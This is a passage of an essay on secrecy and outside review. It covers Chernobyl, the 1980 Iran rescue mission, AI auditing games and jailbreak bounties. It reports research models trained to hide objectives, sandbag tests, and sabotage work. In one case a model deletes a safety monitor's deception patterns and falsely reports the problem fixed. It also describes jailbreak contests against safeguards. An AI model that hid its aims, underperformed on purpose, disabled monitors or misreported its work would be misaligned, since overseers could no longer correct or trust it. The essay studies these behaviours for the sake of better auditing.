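The plants did get a new rule limiting the rod margin. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the limits dated from the Leningrad accident. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the limits were meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. Dyatlov had good reason to stress what he had not been told, because a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison, but the IAEA advisers also concluded that operators misunderstood the rule. Feynman had warned the colonel at Oak Ridge about this kind of unexplained instruction.

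In 1977 the designers proposed pushing short rods up into the bottom of the core during a shutdown, to cancel the graphite's effect. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl's reactor 4, never got this change. In 1980 the reactor's design institute reported that withdrawing rods made the steam effect worse, and that power could become very uneven when the reactor ran at low output. The designers later used this study in a safety analysis for a planned extension of the Chernobyl plant. A fuel failure at Chernobyl's reactor 1 in 1982 also led to little change.

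In late 1983, engineers measured the rod effect directly while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the new reactor 4 at Chernobyl. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown after a cut in power might speed up the reaction, and that "a more thorough analysis" would probably reveal other dangers. Proposals followed to redesign the rods, study the reactor's behavior in emergencies, and meanwhile limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. Shteynberg's commission thought these steps might have prevented the disaster.

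The design institute wrote to the plants on February 2, 1984. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation of the letter. The mailing list includes Viktor Brukhanov, Chernobyl's director, so the institute did share the finding. But the letter was reassuring, and it did not mention that the emergency button could destroy a reactor. It described "a known phenomenon" that engineers had seen only when moving some of the rods, never when dropping all at once. Lowering the 24 emergency rods had added just 0.03β, a small fraction of what it would take to lose control.

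The institute suggested that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a meter inside the core. This would still have allowed a margin of three to five rods, well below the existing limit of 15. But nobody added even this suggestion to the operating rules or explained the effect to the operators, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Chornobyl NPP's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, acknowledges that planned upgrades to RBMKs came very slowly or not at all.

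The Soviet industry had therefore managed the first three of the five steps to catching a flaw, but failed at the last two, reporting the flaw and getting someone to act. More reviewers would mostly have rediscovered what the designers knew. Chernobyl needed someone with the authority to insist on repairs, or operators who understood what would happen if they withdrew too many rods.

### How the operators got the blame

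Five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research on RBMK safety, told its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design was responsible. Volkov then wrote to the country's leaders. By the end of May, experts at the power ministry had also blamed the rods and the steam effect, along with staff mistakes. In June, Aleksandrov, whose institute was responsible for the reactor's physics, chaired two meetings of a government council that blamed the accident entirely on the staff. This is a much better example of Kantrowitz's "cherished errors" than anything in the Manhattan Project.

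In Vienna in August, the Soviet experts described the steam effect but not the flaw in the rods. The IAEA advisers praised their "frank and open presentation", found the explanation plausible and didn't try to develop others. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals also welcomed the emphasis on human error, because they needed to convince their own public that such an accident couldn't happen at home.

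Some of the violations reported in 1986 turned out not to be violations. The advisers, relying only on what the Soviet experts told them, had written that rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but there was no such rule. They had also written that an automatic shutdown would have saved the reactor if the operators hadn't disabled it. But that shutdown would have sent the same rods into the core, so it might have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner.

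Outsiders soon found what the Soviet experts had left out. When analysts abroad tried to reproduce the surge using the data from Vienna, some found that the steam effect alone was too weak and suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect at a conference in 1987, about a year after the first meeting. This is good evidence for the value of outside review, although knowing that the reactor had exploded gave the analysts a major clue.

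The 1992 report did not clear the operators. They had broken the rule on the rod margin and changed the test as they went along, when they should have stopped. With nearly all the rods at the top of the core, a shutdown would have been slow to take effect even if the rods had been properly designed.

### Secrecy and its rivals

The reactor came to be so dangerous in large part because of cost. The designers accepted a large steam effect to get more energy out of each load of fuel. Their 1965 draft had 68 emergency rods, with absorbing parts that spanned the full height of the core. The final design for the first RBMKs had 21, with shorter absorbing parts.

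Cost is a weaker explanation for the failure to make simple changes before the accident. Less than a month and a half after it, the authorities announced plans to double the minimum margin to 30 rods and adjust the upper stops so that most rods always stayed 1.2 meters inside the core. These changes raised fuel costs somewhat but did not require a new reactor, and explaining the danger to the operators would have cost almost nothing.

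Complacency is a stronger alternative explanation. Many people in the industry believed that the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never occur. The designers hadn't worked out how severe the effect could be, partly because Soviet computers were outdated and suitable three-dimensional models became available only shortly before the accident. If they didn't understand the danger, they couldn't have been hiding it. The Soviet industry also failed to act on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, such as the need for better operator training. Those lessons were public, so secrecy can't explain that failure.

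Regulation was weak too. Until 1984, the nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry that had developed the RBMK, so it would have had to challenge its own superiors to object to the design. Shteynberg's commission found that the design of reactor 4 violated nine articles of the 1974 safety rules. The designers were supposed to list any violations and get permission for them, but they listed none, and the regulator approved the design. Publishing the design might have made up for some of this weakness, because independent physicists could have compared it with the rules.

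The case against secrecy is therefore clearest for the 1975 Leningrad accident, because officials gave a misleading explanation and the people running similar reactors never learned the real one. Complacency and rank probably mattered more than secrecy in the case of the rod effect, since the finding reached the plants but nobody with authority followed it up. Secrecy may still have helped the complacency last, because critics outside the industry couldn't challenge a judgment they had never seen.

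A clear warning might not have been enough. On the morning before the accident, the staff kept the reactor running for hours with a calculated margin of about 13 rods, although the rule required a shutdown. They had noted that the computer was leaving some rods out of its count. Shteynberg's commission believed the staff might have acted differently had they known that the margin also determined whether the emergency button would work.

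## The plan for the 1980 Iran hostage rescue

In 1980, American helicopter pilots on a secret mission to rescue hostages in Iran flew into huge clouds of dust. The mission's weather specialists knew such clouds occurred there, but secrecy rules kept them from talking to the pilots.

Operation Eagle Claw was an attempt to rescue 53 Americans whom Iranian militants were holding hostage in Tehran. On the evening of April 24, 1980, eight Navy helicopters left the aircraft carrier Nimitz for a landing site code-named Desert One, nearly 600 nautical miles away. Six transport planes were to meet them there with fuel and troops. The helicopters would then carry the troops to a hiding place near Tehran, and the next night the troops would storm the US embassy.

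The plan required at least six working helicopters at Desert One. One crew abandoned its helicopter on the way because of a warning about a rotor blade. Another turned back in the dust after some of its instruments failed, and a third helicopter arrived with a broken hydraulic pump. That left five of the eight, so the commanders called off the mission with President Carter's agreement. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of the transport planes, and eight men died.

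The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, asked six officers who had played no part in the mission to review it. The public version of their findings, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), is usually called the Holloway report after the group's chairman, Admiral James Holloway. *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff* is blunter. Odom, an Army officer working at the White House, wrote it in secret after reading the classified version of the report.

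### A plan without outside critics

Early on, the planners considered asking a few people with experience of similar raids to criticize the plan as it developed. They decided against it because they wanted as few people as possible to know about the mission, so they reviewed their own work. They also tested many parts of the plan in exercises.

The Joint Chiefs heard three briefings, but to preserve secrecy, the staff who would normally study a plan for them were not involved. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody issued a final written plan before the mission, so the Chiefs had no complete document to study on their own. Odom sat in on one briefing and wondered how they could know what they claimed to know about whether the plan would work. According to *Disaster at Desert One* (Valliere, 1992), none of the Chiefs had specific experience of special operations.

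General James Vaught, who commanded the task force, set up a three-man "murder board" to look for flaws in the plan, and it led to some improvements. But its members belonged to the task force. Colonel James Kyle, the commander at Desert One, later admitted that they probably should have come from outside.

An outside critic might have asked how pilots should respond to a rotor blade warning. The warning meant that a blade was losing the nitrogen sealed inside it, perhaps because of a crack, but perhaps only because of a leaky valve. A crew had stopped a training flight after such a warning, and nobody asked whether pilots should do the same on the real mission. Pilots had grounds for caution, since related helicopters had suffered 31 cracks and three crashes, but this model had flown more than 38,000 hours without one. The Air Force let crews of similar helicopters fly at moderate speeds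 for up to five hours after a warning, long enough to have reached Desert One.

Edward Seiffert, who led the helicopter pilots, said afterward that he might have recommended a different rule if he had known the helicopter model's record. Nobody had hidden the record from him, but secrecy kept out people who might have told him to look for it.

There was also confusion about whether the mission needed six helicopters. Charles Pitman, a Marine officer who helped prepare it, later said that the troops had practiced a version with five that would leave some people behind. Kyle wrote that Seiffert and the commander of the ground troops both swore they had never heard of it. If that version was workable, a written plan would have let its supporters argue for it before the night of the mission.

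### Crews who trained apart

The helicopter and transport crews did not always meet to discuss joint exercises before and after them. Some transport crews flew straight home and sent in their comments. The whole force never rehearsed the final plan together. The planners tested the Desert One stage with two transport planes and four helicopters, but on the night of the mission there were six of each. The engines were roaring, and it was dark and dusty. Some helicopter pilots did not recognize the people giving them orders.

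The reviewers concluded that a full rehearsal would have been worth the security risk. But they thought better command at Desert One would not have saved the mission, which was already short of helicopters.

Secrecy was only one cause of the confusion. The Joint Chiefs had built the task force from scratch instead of using an existing contingency plan, partly for secrecy and partly because they thought it would be faster. According to the Holloway report, Pitman believed he was in charge of the helicopter force, while Vaught may have thought otherwise. Pitman later told Valliere that he had not been. Odom put much of the blame on the armed services' reluctance to work under a joint command, which less secrecy would not have solved.

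### What the pilots did not know about the dust

Fine dust in Iran can hang in the air for hours after the wind drops, sometimes a hundred miles from the storm that raised it. The weather team had a table showing how often this happened in each place and month. Benson (2007) recounts in *Weather and the Wreckage at Desert-One* that the team's leading officer, Captain Donald Buchanan, asked to visit the crews and brief them on the hazard, but the task force refused. An intelligence officer passed weather information to the pilots instead, so they could not question the forecasters. The helicopter pilots never received the annex to the plan that contained the table.

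A briefing would have prepared the pilots for dust, but forecasters could not have warned them that there was dust that night. Satellites could not detect it in the dark, so Buchanan forecast mostly clear skies. Holloway's group therefore thought direct contact with forecasters was unlikely to have changed the outcome, although it might have helped the pilots make better decisions. The group still considered it a mistake to keep pilots and forecasters apart, and doubted that a visit from a weather officer would have revealed the mission.

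A plane sent ahead along the route would have found the dust. The planners had rejected sending one because another aircraft might attract attention. They had also decided against having transport planes guide the helicopters, for reasons other than secrecy. They expected good weather and thought the difference in speed would complicate the flight. The reviewers concluded that with guides, the helicopter that turned back would most likely have reached Desert One. Odom called the absence of guides "wholly inexcusable", since an American raid in Vietnam had used them ten years earlier.

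Even without guides, one radio message might have kept the pilot who turned back from doing so. Kyle's transport plane flew through both dust clouds ahead of the helicopters, but he kept radio silence. The pilot was about 25 minutes from clear air when he turned back, and later said he probably would have continued if he had known. According to Benson, the helicopters had no secure radios, but Kyle could have sent a prearranged code word. The reviewers also thought there were ways to pass on the information with little risk of exposing the mission.

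With that helicopter, the force would have had the six it needed. But the helicopters had arrived up to 85 minutes late, and the next stage also had to take place in darkness. The reviewers warned that continuing with six could have led to something worse.

### How much secrecy was worth keeping

The planners also limited the number of helicopters partly to avoid detection. According to the Holloway report, a planner without that concern would probably have asked for at least ten. If each helicopter had an 80% chance of reaching Desert One in working order, and their failures were independent, a force of eight would have had at least six left 80% of the time, and a force of ten 97% of the time. The real gain would have been smaller because the same dust could stop several helicopters at once.

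The reviewers were inconsistent about whether extra helicopters would have made the mission harder to keep secret. In their detailed analysis, they listed a greater risk of detection as a drawback, but in their conclusions they wrote that more helicopters could have joined the carrier without reducing security.

The reviewers found the overall question of secrecy the hardest to settle. They agreed that success depended completely on surprise, because the rescuers had to reach the embassy before the captors could kill or move the hostages. They were reluctant to criticize rules that had kept the mission hidden until the aircraft had left Iran. They proposed only slightly looser rules, mainly within the task force, and thought most of their suggestions could have been adopted safely under a more precise security plan.

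The fear of leaks was reasonable. John Pustay, an assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Valliere that the White House leaked incessantly at the time and the Pentagon leaked often. The captors' response to the failed mission also showed how they might have reacted to a leak. They split up the hostages, and by the end of August 1980 American planners thought about half were still in Tehran, at several sites, and the rest were scattered around the country. This estimate comes from the State Department's *Message From Joint Task Delta to 1st Special Operations Wing*, written by officers preparing a second rescue. The officers rejected Holloway's criticism and insisted that strict secrecy was "essential then and an absolute imperative now."

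This is a strong argument for hiding the mission from Iran and the press, but a weaker one for keeping forecasters away from pilots, since both groups already had access to secret information about the mission. Szilard had made much the same distinction during the Manhattan Project. Odom thought the reviewers had criticized some aspects of security too harshly, but agreed that secrecy had made most of the other major problems worse.

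Preparations for the second rescue suggest that a larger group could keep a secret. *Memorandum From the Commander of the Joint Task Force (Vaught)*, written in the summer of 1980, reported that 2,477 people and 136 aircraft had been involved so far, with "no known disabling compromise". But Vaught was judging his own operation, and many participants may have known only the cover story, a series of training exercises.

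A simple calculation shows how much a few extra reviewers would need to contribute. Suppose a mission has a 50% chance of success if it stays secret and none if it leaks. (In January, when the plan was still at an earlier stage, Turner, in *Memorandum for the Record by Director of Central Intelligence Turner*, called 50% optimistic.) If five reviewers each have a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of one another, the mission stays secret with probability

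0.99^5 ≈ 0.95

To offset this risk, the reviewers would have to raise the chance of success from 50% to about 53%. A serious review could plausibly do that by finding one major flaw. The required gain would be larger if a leak were likely to get hostages killed, because that would be worse than the actual failed mission, which the hostages survived.

### A small group to attack the plan

The Holloway report recommended that the Joint Chiefs consider setting up a permanent Special Operations Advisory Panel of perhaps five to seven senior officers, some possibly retired. Members would keep their security clearances and serve terms of up to three years, so that the panel regularly gained people with recent experience. When a crisis began, several members would review the plan but take no part in writing it.

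Such a panel could replace much of the criticism that the Chiefs' own staff would normally provide. It could insist on a written plan, look for the worst thing that might happen at each stage, and ask why nothing had been done about it. It could have questioned the number of helicopters, the lack of guides and the blade rule months before the mission, without knowing what the weather would be.

Members would also have less reason to defend the plan than the people who wrote it. After the mission, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a review of the weather support, and Buchanan served on the three-man review team. According to Benson, the team found that all the forecasts had been accurate, "failing only to predict the suspended dust."

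But a panel that sees only polished briefings may do little better than the Chiefs did. Odom regretted encouraging confidence in the mission when he had seen too little of the rehearsals and staff organization for himself. The planners later left him out of the final briefings. Reviewers need to see training records and talk to the crews as well as the commanders.

Even with full access, a panel can't replace a rehearsal or contact between people who hold different parts of the information. Its members might have predicted confusion at Desert One, but the crews still had to practice in those conditions to find out what would go wrong and learn to deal with it. The panel could also have recommended that Buchanan brief the pilots, but they would still have needed to hear from him.

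The panel's members could also share blind spots. Holloway's group suggested in its analysis that the panel include people from outside the military, such as a retired CIA officer, but its final recommendation mentioned only military officers. The group itself was entirely military. Turner, the head of the CIA, objected furiously in *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Turner* that it had misunderstood how spies gather information and had proposed putting the wrong official in charge. But he was defending his own agency, and one of the reviewers, General Samuel Wilson, had been deputy to an earlier head of the CIA, so the dispute is weak evidence of a blind spot. A panel can also miss a flaw by examining too little, as when the experts who reviewed the Clipper chip's cipher postponed examining the escrow system.

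A panel with security clearances can also be too reluctant to assign blame. Odom thought the evidence in the Holloway report justified forcing very senior people to resign, and that the reviewers had hedged their judgments to avoid blaming anyone openly. Holloway's group wrote that it had found no sign of culpable neglect or incompetence. Nobody has shown that the reviewers held back, but they were judging colleagues, and three of the six were still serving in the military.

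Finally, the panel would only advise the Joint Chiefs. If the Chiefs dismissed a warning, the panel's members could not take it to the public or to outside experts without breaking secrecy. Evaluators working under confidentiality agreements at AI companies may face the same constraint. Such a panel is therefore much less useful when the people in charge have already made up their minds.

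## An experiment in finding a planted flaw in a language model

Researchers can plant a flaw in a language model, give people different kinds of access to the model, and see who finds the flaw. This is close to replaying a past failure with better-informed reviewers to see what they would have caught, which nobody can do with Chernobyl or Desert One.

The best-known of these auditing games appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude to pursue an aim and conceal it. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model under a time limit. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth team did not find it with only black-box access, which let it send the model messages and read the replies.

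### A model that exploited its grader

Companies often train a language model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers. The language model learns to write whatever scores well, even where the scores are wrong. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They first trained Claude on made-up documents that presented these biases as research findings. Then they trained it to act on 47 of the 52 and hide the reason. The model also acted on the other five, which it had only read about. It had therefore learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

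A team with black-box access could notice the model's habits, such as adding chocolate to unlikely recipes. But to win, a team had to find the one aim behind dozens of these habits. Any one habit could have many explanations, and asking the model about its motives helped little because it had learned to hide them.

The successful teams had other kinds of evidence. They could search the training data and use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations (the numbers it computes while it works) into patterns that people can often label. They also got some evidence from the model's outputs under unusual conditions. For example, a model made to write the user's side of a conversation may include information that it has learned to leave out of the assistant's replies.

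The training data probably mattered most. The made-up documents described the biases in plain English, so a team that suspected reward models were involved could find the documents by searching for that term. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), when tools for reading activations worked in earlier rounds of this game, they did so by helping auditors trace the odd behavior to its source in the data.

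With only four teams and one model, the result could be luck. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with black-box access. The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, because the winners had both.

The flaw may have been unusually easy to find, since Marks and colleagues had left a written description of it in the data. A flaw that arises by accident might leave no such description. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model. In Braz and Bacchelli's experiment, many developers found a vulnerability only after someone told them it was there. The game also included no harmless models, so no team could lose by wrongly reporting a flaw in one.

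### Games with harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could, which might hide a dangerous ability. The auditors, based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, received the weights of five models but no information about their training. Two of the models were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though two of them had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

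After 160 person-hours, the auditors had judged one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each harmless model, and the only model they were willing to release was sandbagging. A tool that read the models' activations gave better indications, but it also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

In a second round, they could train the models further. Training on a single worked example restored a sandbagging model's full performance on a task, which exposed the one they had wanted to release. They ran out of time to try the method on every model and task, and finished with two of five correct, slightly below the 2.5 expected from flipping coins. The method also sometimes improved harmless models, so although access to the weights let them run better tests, they still had to decide which results to believe.

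Auditing worked much better in an easier game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The main evidence was the models' behavior in about 2,100 simulated conversations. In one, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and reported that the problem was fixed.

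Outputs can therefore be enough to find a flaw that a model does little to conceal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) provides more evidence for this from models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors with black-box access did much better on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

Black-box auditors did worst on a flaw that appeared only in narrow circumstances. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favor a particular politician, but only with certain users. Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about never detected the favoritism with any of five standard black-box techniques, even when they knew the circumstances in which it appeared. With the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and many still failed every time. However,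 an AI system that read samples of the training data could pick out planted examples.

### AI systems as auditors

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. An AI agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt, so researchers can run it hundreds of times and measure which tools help.

In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an AI agent had won the game designed by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. The agent had tools for searching the training data and reading activations. It often stuck to an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

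That is a large gain, but smaller than independent attempts could have produced. If each independent attempt had a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43% with four attempts and 75% with ten. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the system sometimes failed to select the right answer when an agent had found it.

A single game provides little evidence about other flaws, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors for *AuditBench*. These included a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

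| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, from prompts by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, from prompts by a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Model continues a reply that someone else began, from prompts by a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

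The three best tools used only inputs and outputs, which seems to contradict the result of the game that Marks and colleagues ran. But none of the auditors here could search the training data. The best tools also required more control than many commercial chat services allow, since an ordinary customer can't always make a model continue raw text or write the user's messages. An outside auditor with "black-box access" may therefore have less access than these auditors had.

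Most of the improvement was on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. The hardest models had learned it from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Reading activations sometimes helped. With ordinary chat, the auditor recognized one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, though two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. In other cases, the auditor had the evidence but misread it. The test records for one model showed it growing more and more enthusiastic during conversations, which the auditor mistook for eagerness to agree with the user.

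Models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist, so the success rates are probably out of date. The ranking of the tools could also change if better auditors can get more information from activations.

A newer tool from Anthropic already helps with this. It uses one copy of a model trained to describe activations in words and another trained to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description captured something real. In a version of the game from 2025, an AI auditor that had this tool but no training data found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other ways of reading activations. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so researchers look for recurring themes and check them with other methods.

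Auditors that could search the whole training archive did worse than auditors that could search only the earliest part, where the made-up documents were. Those with the whole archive tended to assume that the problem came from later training and spent their time there. An outside reviewer given a huge archive and no guidance could easily make the same mistake.

### Can AI reviewers replace outside people?

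A secretive company could run AI auditors on its unreleased models continuously without giving outsiders access, but so far AI auditors have not done well enough to work alone. In the sabotage game, the AI auditor by itself found only one of the three saboteurs. It correctly flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but its overall report left them out because all five models also misbehaved in many less serious ways. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Better summaries might prevent such omissions.

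Flaws shared by the auditor and the model it audits are a harder problem. Anthropic's experiments have mostly used Claude models to audit other Claude models. If training distorts the judgment of a whole family of models, the auditor may have the same distortion and fail to detect it. Treutlein and colleagues point out that Anthropic also uses Claude to write training data, monitor AI agents and assess new models, so a flawed model could weaken the checks on its successors. In their game, one of the two supposedly harmless models produced a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

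Adding auditors built by other companies as a precaution may help less than one might hope, because Goel and colleagues found that capable models make increasingly similar mistakes. Anthropic's auditing games don't settle the question, because they didn't compare auditors from different developers on the same flaws.

An AI auditor inside a company also reports to that company. The Soviet nuclear industry had already measured the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods, so having a machine measure it again would have changed little. An outside person can insist on an answer and, if the terms of access allow it, tell others. AI systems could take over much of the searching, but someone independent still needs to choose what they look for and read the results.

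### The argument over black-box access

A year before Marks and colleagues ran their game, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the general case for giving auditors more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, so an auditor who tries some of them can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out.

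White-box access makes other methods possible because it lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. The auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model toward failure, instead of guessing. Further training can show whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove is still there. Activations might also help rule out a flaw, such as a tendency to tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If the activations contained no trace of the user's politics, that would be much stronger evidence against the flaw than a few hundred evenhanded answers.

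Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, training data and the results of internal tests. They warned that a weak audit can do harm by creating unearned trust. Some of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, so they had a professional interest in better access, but that doesn't affect the logic of their argument.

The later experiments support some parts of their case more than others. Access to training data and permission to train a model further both helped a great deal. Reading activations has helped less consistently, and nobody has yet used it to establish that a frontier model has no hidden aims.

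*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a necessary minimum because it works on any kind of model, shows how the system actually behaves, and carries less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues would use black-box tests too, so this position is compatible with most of what they want. The disagreement is over when an auditor needs deeper access.

While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues note that Google gave no evidence for this.

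The industry's more recent position is milder. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by an association of leading AI developers, welcomes outside assessment "in appropriate contexts". But it warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests exactly, because the methods would reveal sensitive information or depend on trade secrets or computer systems that a company can't share securely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company by default gives assessors models that are ready or intended for the public, and provides deeper access under strict security when a test requires it. It also reports that when OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone could make one of its models through further training, it asked outsiders to review its experiments instead of running their own, because few organizations outside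 the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise.

Giving auditors access to a model's weights creates a risk of theft, but they don't need to take a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools remotely on the company's computers, or work in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and professional rules already bind financial auditors who see confidential accounts. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies often hire each other's researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly concludes that auditors need deep access, but that it must be secure because some details should stay confidential. Remote access still has to be designed carefully, because someone who can request enough of the model's internal numbers may be able to reconstruct the weights.

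A thief can't run a model from its training data alone, but if the data leaked, a rival could learn a lot about how the company works, and copyright holders might find grounds to sue. A company could reduce both risks by letting an outside auditor write the instructions for an AI system that reads the data on the company's own computers and passes on only suspicious items. Lamerton and Roger tested the reading step with an AI system that rated 100 random samples from each dataset. It identified planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms than at higher concentrations. A real flaw might come from a far smaller share of the data, and the auditor would still need a way to check that the company had given the system all of it.

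## Outside red-teaming of AI safeguards

In the auditing games, a few small teams searched for planted flaws. AI companies have also let hundreds of outsiders attack the safeguards on real models, usually for prize money. Most of these testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get help from a model that its developer has tried to block. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons, so whoever has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

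### An invited bounty and an open challenge

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's replies. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty on a prototype. Anthropic chose the participants from 800 applicants, who included professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. In February 2025 it opened a later version to the public for a week and published the results in a blog post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

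| | Invited bounty on the prototype | Open challenge on a later version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours of work | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Questions to get answered | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

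(Exactly 339 people got past the first question of the open challenge, so the count may leave out everyone who tried and failed.)

The later version held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got through all eight questions. One of them, a team of two, did it with a single jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.

The difference between one universal jailbreak and none could easily be luck. Suppose the prototype was just as easy to break as the later version, so that testers would find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be

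e^(−4,720 / 3,700) ≈ 28%

Another difference is harder to attribute to chance. Four participants in the open challenge got detailed answers to every question, using one jailbreak or several. In the bounty, nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions, even across all their reports. If bounty participants had succeeded at the open challenge's rate, about five would be expected to get detailed answers to all ten, and the chance of nobody doing so would be under 1%.

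But the two tests differed in too many other ways to show whether the larger, unscreened crowd was better at finding flaws. The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it very hard to break and useless as a product. The improved classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The open challenge also had fewer questions, all on one subject, and an automated grader that showed participants whether an answer was good enough. Bounty participants could usually retry only once after feedback. A fair comparison would have given both groups the same classifiers, questions and grader.

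The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal of the bounty, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. The bounty did pay for partial success. Sharma and colleagues found that none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but nine answered more than six. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, and only four answered the hardest.

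One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions, but it relied on a mistake in Anthropic's installation of the classifiers that let a little text through after the classifiers had flagged it. As with the Clipper chip, the component being tested was sounder than the system around it.

### What half a million attempts missed

Anthropic has continued to pay outsiders to attack its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions, using eight questions for each. It classed a flaw as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

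| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Second | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Third | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Fourth | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the first version, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one for the second, after 100 hours. They found none for the third or fourth. Unlike the prototype, the fourth achieved this without a high refusal rate, refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

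The apparent improvement from the third version to the fourth depends on a single flaw. If the fourth were no better than the third, testers would find an average of 1.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, and would have a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even if the fourth were no better than the first, that chance would be about 12%.

Bounty participants made more than half a million attempts on the third version without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A company that relied on the bounty alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and adding more participants of the same kind might not have helped.

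### Contests to break AI agents

An AI agent can send messages, buy things and change files, so someone who gets past its safeguards can do damage directly. In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

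About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues also report a rate of 12.7%, which is successes divided by user sessions instead of attempts. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of rule-breaking the contest covered.

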